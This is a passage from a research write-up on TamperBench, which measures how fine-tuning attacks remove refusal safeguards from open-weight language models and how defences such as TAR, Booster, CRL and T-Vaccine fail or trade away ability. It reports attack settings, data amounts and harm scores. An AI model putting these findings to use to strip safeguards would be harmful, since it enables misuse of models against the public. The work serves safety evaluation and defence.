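Both methods also weakened refusals when the team trained on harmless book passages, with little loss of ability. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.35 across the two harmless attacks, far below the scores from training on harmful examples. This result agrees with the accidental weakening that Qi's and Dombrowski's teams had found.

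The embedding attack raised the scores of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models less than the fine-tuning attacks did. The team did not search for the embedding attack's best hyperparameters, because one run takes seven to eight times as much computation as a fine-tuning attack. This may partly explain its ranking.

An average across 21 models could hide large differences between attacks on individual models. Such differences are unlikely on the undefended 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, whose average scores across the malicious attacks are all between 0.82 and 0.85 and whose highest scores are between 0.86 and 0.90. All 21 models, defended or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

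### Differences between models

Smaller models score lower after an attack. Qwen3 0.6B Base averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, and Qwen3 8B Base averaged 0.84. The smaller model's safeguards were no stronger, since the two models refused about equally often, in 12% and 10% of cases. It scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

After the attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 models were slightly less harmful than the base models, while the post-trained Llama 3 models were generally more harmful than theirs. The post-trained Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, for example, had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base model, and refused more often. Both versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters refused 10% of the time, but the post-trained one gave slightly better answers when it complied. Training a model to follow instructions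 can therefore help an attacker, because the model keeps that skill after the attack removes most of its refusals.

The models also started from different scores. Mistral 7B Instruct scored 0.64 before any attack, so its final score of 0.90 reflects how weak its safeguards already were more than how easily fine-tuning removed them.

### What the limit on lost ability hides

Without the MMLU-Pro limit, the highest StrongREJECT scores often came from badly damaged models. In the most harmful full-parameter run on Qwen3 8B, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, not far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Hossain and colleagues argue that such a model is unlikely to help anyone do serious harm, whatever its StrongREJECT score.

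The benchmark's main results leave these runs out, which is sensible for measuring what an attacker can achieve. The near-equal scores of 0.82 and 0.81 therefore compare only successful runs and don't show how many attempts failed with each method. If full fine-tuning wrecks a model more often, an attacker needs more tries to get the same result, and each try takes far more memory than a LoRA run.

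One collapse isn't enough to show whether full fine-tuning is the more destructive method. It came from the most extreme of 40 runs, chosen for harm alone, and a careful attacker would have discarded it. LoRA involves a similar trade-off between harm and ability. In a side experiment with 70 LoRA trials per setting on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, increasing the harmful data from 64 examples to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70, but the team notes that the larger dataset may also reduce ability.

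The 10% limit is a matter of judgement. Relaxing it to 20% raised scores further, most noticeably for Qwen3 0.6B and 4B. An attacker who wants a model to write abusive messages might accept a loss of 20%, while one who needs careful technical reasoning might not accept even 10%.

MMLU-Pro is also a narrow measure of ability. To justify relying on it, the team looked at cases in which it had fallen by at least 10%. In 79 to 89% of them, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming had also fallen by at least 10%. A fall in MMLU-Pro therefore usually comes with wider damage. But the limit assumes that a model whose MMLU-Pro score barely falls has kept its other abilities, and those percentages don't establish that. Dombrowski's LoRA attacks, for example, made models write worse answers while barely changing their multiple-choice scores.

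MMLU-Pro may be an even weaker measure for biology, because changes in it did not correlate with changes in LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. A model could stay within TamperBench's limit and still have lost some of the practical ability that would make it dangerous in that field.

### Larger models, with LoRA only

The team also ran smaller searches, of 30 trials each, on two larger models. All of these attacks used LoRA.

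| Attack | Larger model | Score | 8-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA | Qwen3 32B | 0.86 | Qwen3 8B | 0.81 |
| Harmful LoRA | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.93 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.83 |
| Competing objectives | Qwen3 32B | 0.88 | Qwen3 8B | 0.89 |

The larger models were at least roughly as vulnerable as the smaller ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the harmful LoRA attacks on the larger models used only 64 examples, compared with 1,350 in the main experiments. More data tended to make LoRA attacks stronger, so the larger models might have scored even higher with 1,350 examples. Part of the rise in scores may again come from better answers rather than weaker safeguards.

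These runs don't show how full fine-tuning would compare with LoRA at 32 or 70 billion parameters. By the standard memory accounting, full fine-tuning would need at least 7 GPUs with 80 GB each for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Repeating it 30 times for a search would be a substantial project, whereas a LoRA search needs only the hardware for a single LoRA attack. Full fine-tuning would have to be clearly more effective to justify the extra hardware, and it wasn't in the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

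### How the defences held up

Among the five defended models, TAR (the defence trained against simulated full-parameter attacks) resisted best. It lowered the highest score reached by any attack from 0.88 to 0.76. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model, so refusals account for some of its resistance.

But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. In 22% of its answers, the model wrote out an option instead of giving the letter, and the automatic marking counted these as wrong. When another language model marked the answers more leniently, the score rose to 24%, still far below the scores of every other defended model.

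This low starting point makes the utility limit almost meaningless for TAR. An attacked TAR model passes if it keeps 90% of its 18%, or about 16%. The sampling error of a score near 18% on 560 questions is

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 560) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

which is nearly as large as the permitted fall of 1.8 points. An attack can therefore count as successful although it leaves a model that few attackers would want. TAR does protect against misuse in that sense, but it does so by giving legitimate users a poor model as well.

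CRL, another of the five, trains a model to represent harmful prompts similarly to one another, which is meant to prevent detailed answers to them. It preserved the model's abilities and lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average after malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it. In a 2026 workshop abstract, Hossain and colleagues had described the same defence, under the name Triplet, as often the most robust one. Stronger attacks may explain the change, since the main attacks in the revised paper use 1,350 harmful examples, while the side experiment still uses 64 as the default.

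The team then applied seven defences itself to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using the settings from each defence's original paper where it could. The results fall into three groups:

- **Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD** stayed within 0.04 of the undefended models' average on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. RSN-Tune retrains the neurons most involved in refusals, and SDD trains the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text.
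- **TAR** lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.
- **T-Vaccine and CTRL** cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 38% and 46% to between 7% and 9%, yet the average harm score after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70. CTRL rewrites the training data to favour safe responses.

A score below 10% is no better than guessing, so T-Vaccine and CTRL had ruined the Llama models as general assistants before any attack began. For CTRL, the cause seems to be the training data rather than the method, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture did just as much damage. T-Vaccine's developers had measured ability only after fine-tuning on a customer's task, so they may not have designed it to leave the model useful before that step.

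Faulty copies of the defences could also have explained these poor results, so the team checked each one under easier conditions. After one LoRA attack, Llama 2 7B had a StrongREJECT score of 0.03 with the team's version of Booster and 0.18 without it. The team's T-Vaccine model gave harmful answers 7% of the time after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful, compared with 15% in the original paper. Both defences worked under conditions like those their developers had used, but failed against stronger attacks. RSN-Tune, however, showed no benefit even when the team ran the original developers' code.

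These results cover only attacks that involve training, but Kuo and colleagues reported in May 2026 that defences built to resist fine-tuning are also vulnerable to simple methods that require no training.

### Attack strength and update class

Several of these defences were built for a much weaker attacker than TamperBench assumes. Booster's developers, for instance, mostly tested it on customer data that was no more than 20% harmful. TamperBench therefore includes a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and data that is only 2% harmful. At 16 examples per step, the model sees at most about 20 harmful examples.

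TamperBench used this attack to tune two defences, Booster and TAR-V. TAR-V is a simpler version of TAR that simulates one attack step instead of 64. For each model, TamperBench found the best weakened attack on the undefended version, then searched for the defence settings that best resisted that attack. It then searched again for the best attacks on the defended model, so that the defence wasn't tested only against an attack it had been tuned to resist.

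| Model and tuned defence | Change in score under the weakened attack | Score under the full-strength LoRA attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Booster | 0.56 to 0.07 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, Booster | 0.56 to 0.41 | At least 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TAR-V | 0.39 to 0.22 | At least 0.82 |

Tuning the defences' settings also reduced the capability loss they caused in five of six cases. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 points with its original settings and by 8 with tuned settings. Some of the poor results in the main comparison may therefore come from badly chosen defence settings, although better settings gave no useful protection at full strength.

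Booster's result on Qwen3 8B is the clearest evidence that an attack's strength matters more than whether it uses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Two LoRA attacks on the same defended model produced scores of 0.07 and at least 0.82, while switching between LoRA and full fine-tuning in the main experiments changed the average by 0.01. A developer's report that a model "resists LoRA" therefore means very little unless the developer also states how much harmful data the attacker used, how long the training lasted and how many configurations the attacker tried.

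The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA can still matter to an attacker who makes one attempt with standard settings, as it did in the original TAR tests on biology. TamperBench gives each method 40 attempts to find settings that work, which removes that kind of difference. It ran the weakened attack only with LoRA, so it isn't known whether the defences that withstood it would also withstand an equally weak full-parameter attack.

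The tie between the two methods also applies only to refusals. TamperBench tests no models with filtered pretraining data, on which full fine-tuning is most likely to do better than LoRA, and it doesn't test whether an attack restores unlearned knowledge. Its software could support both kinds of test.
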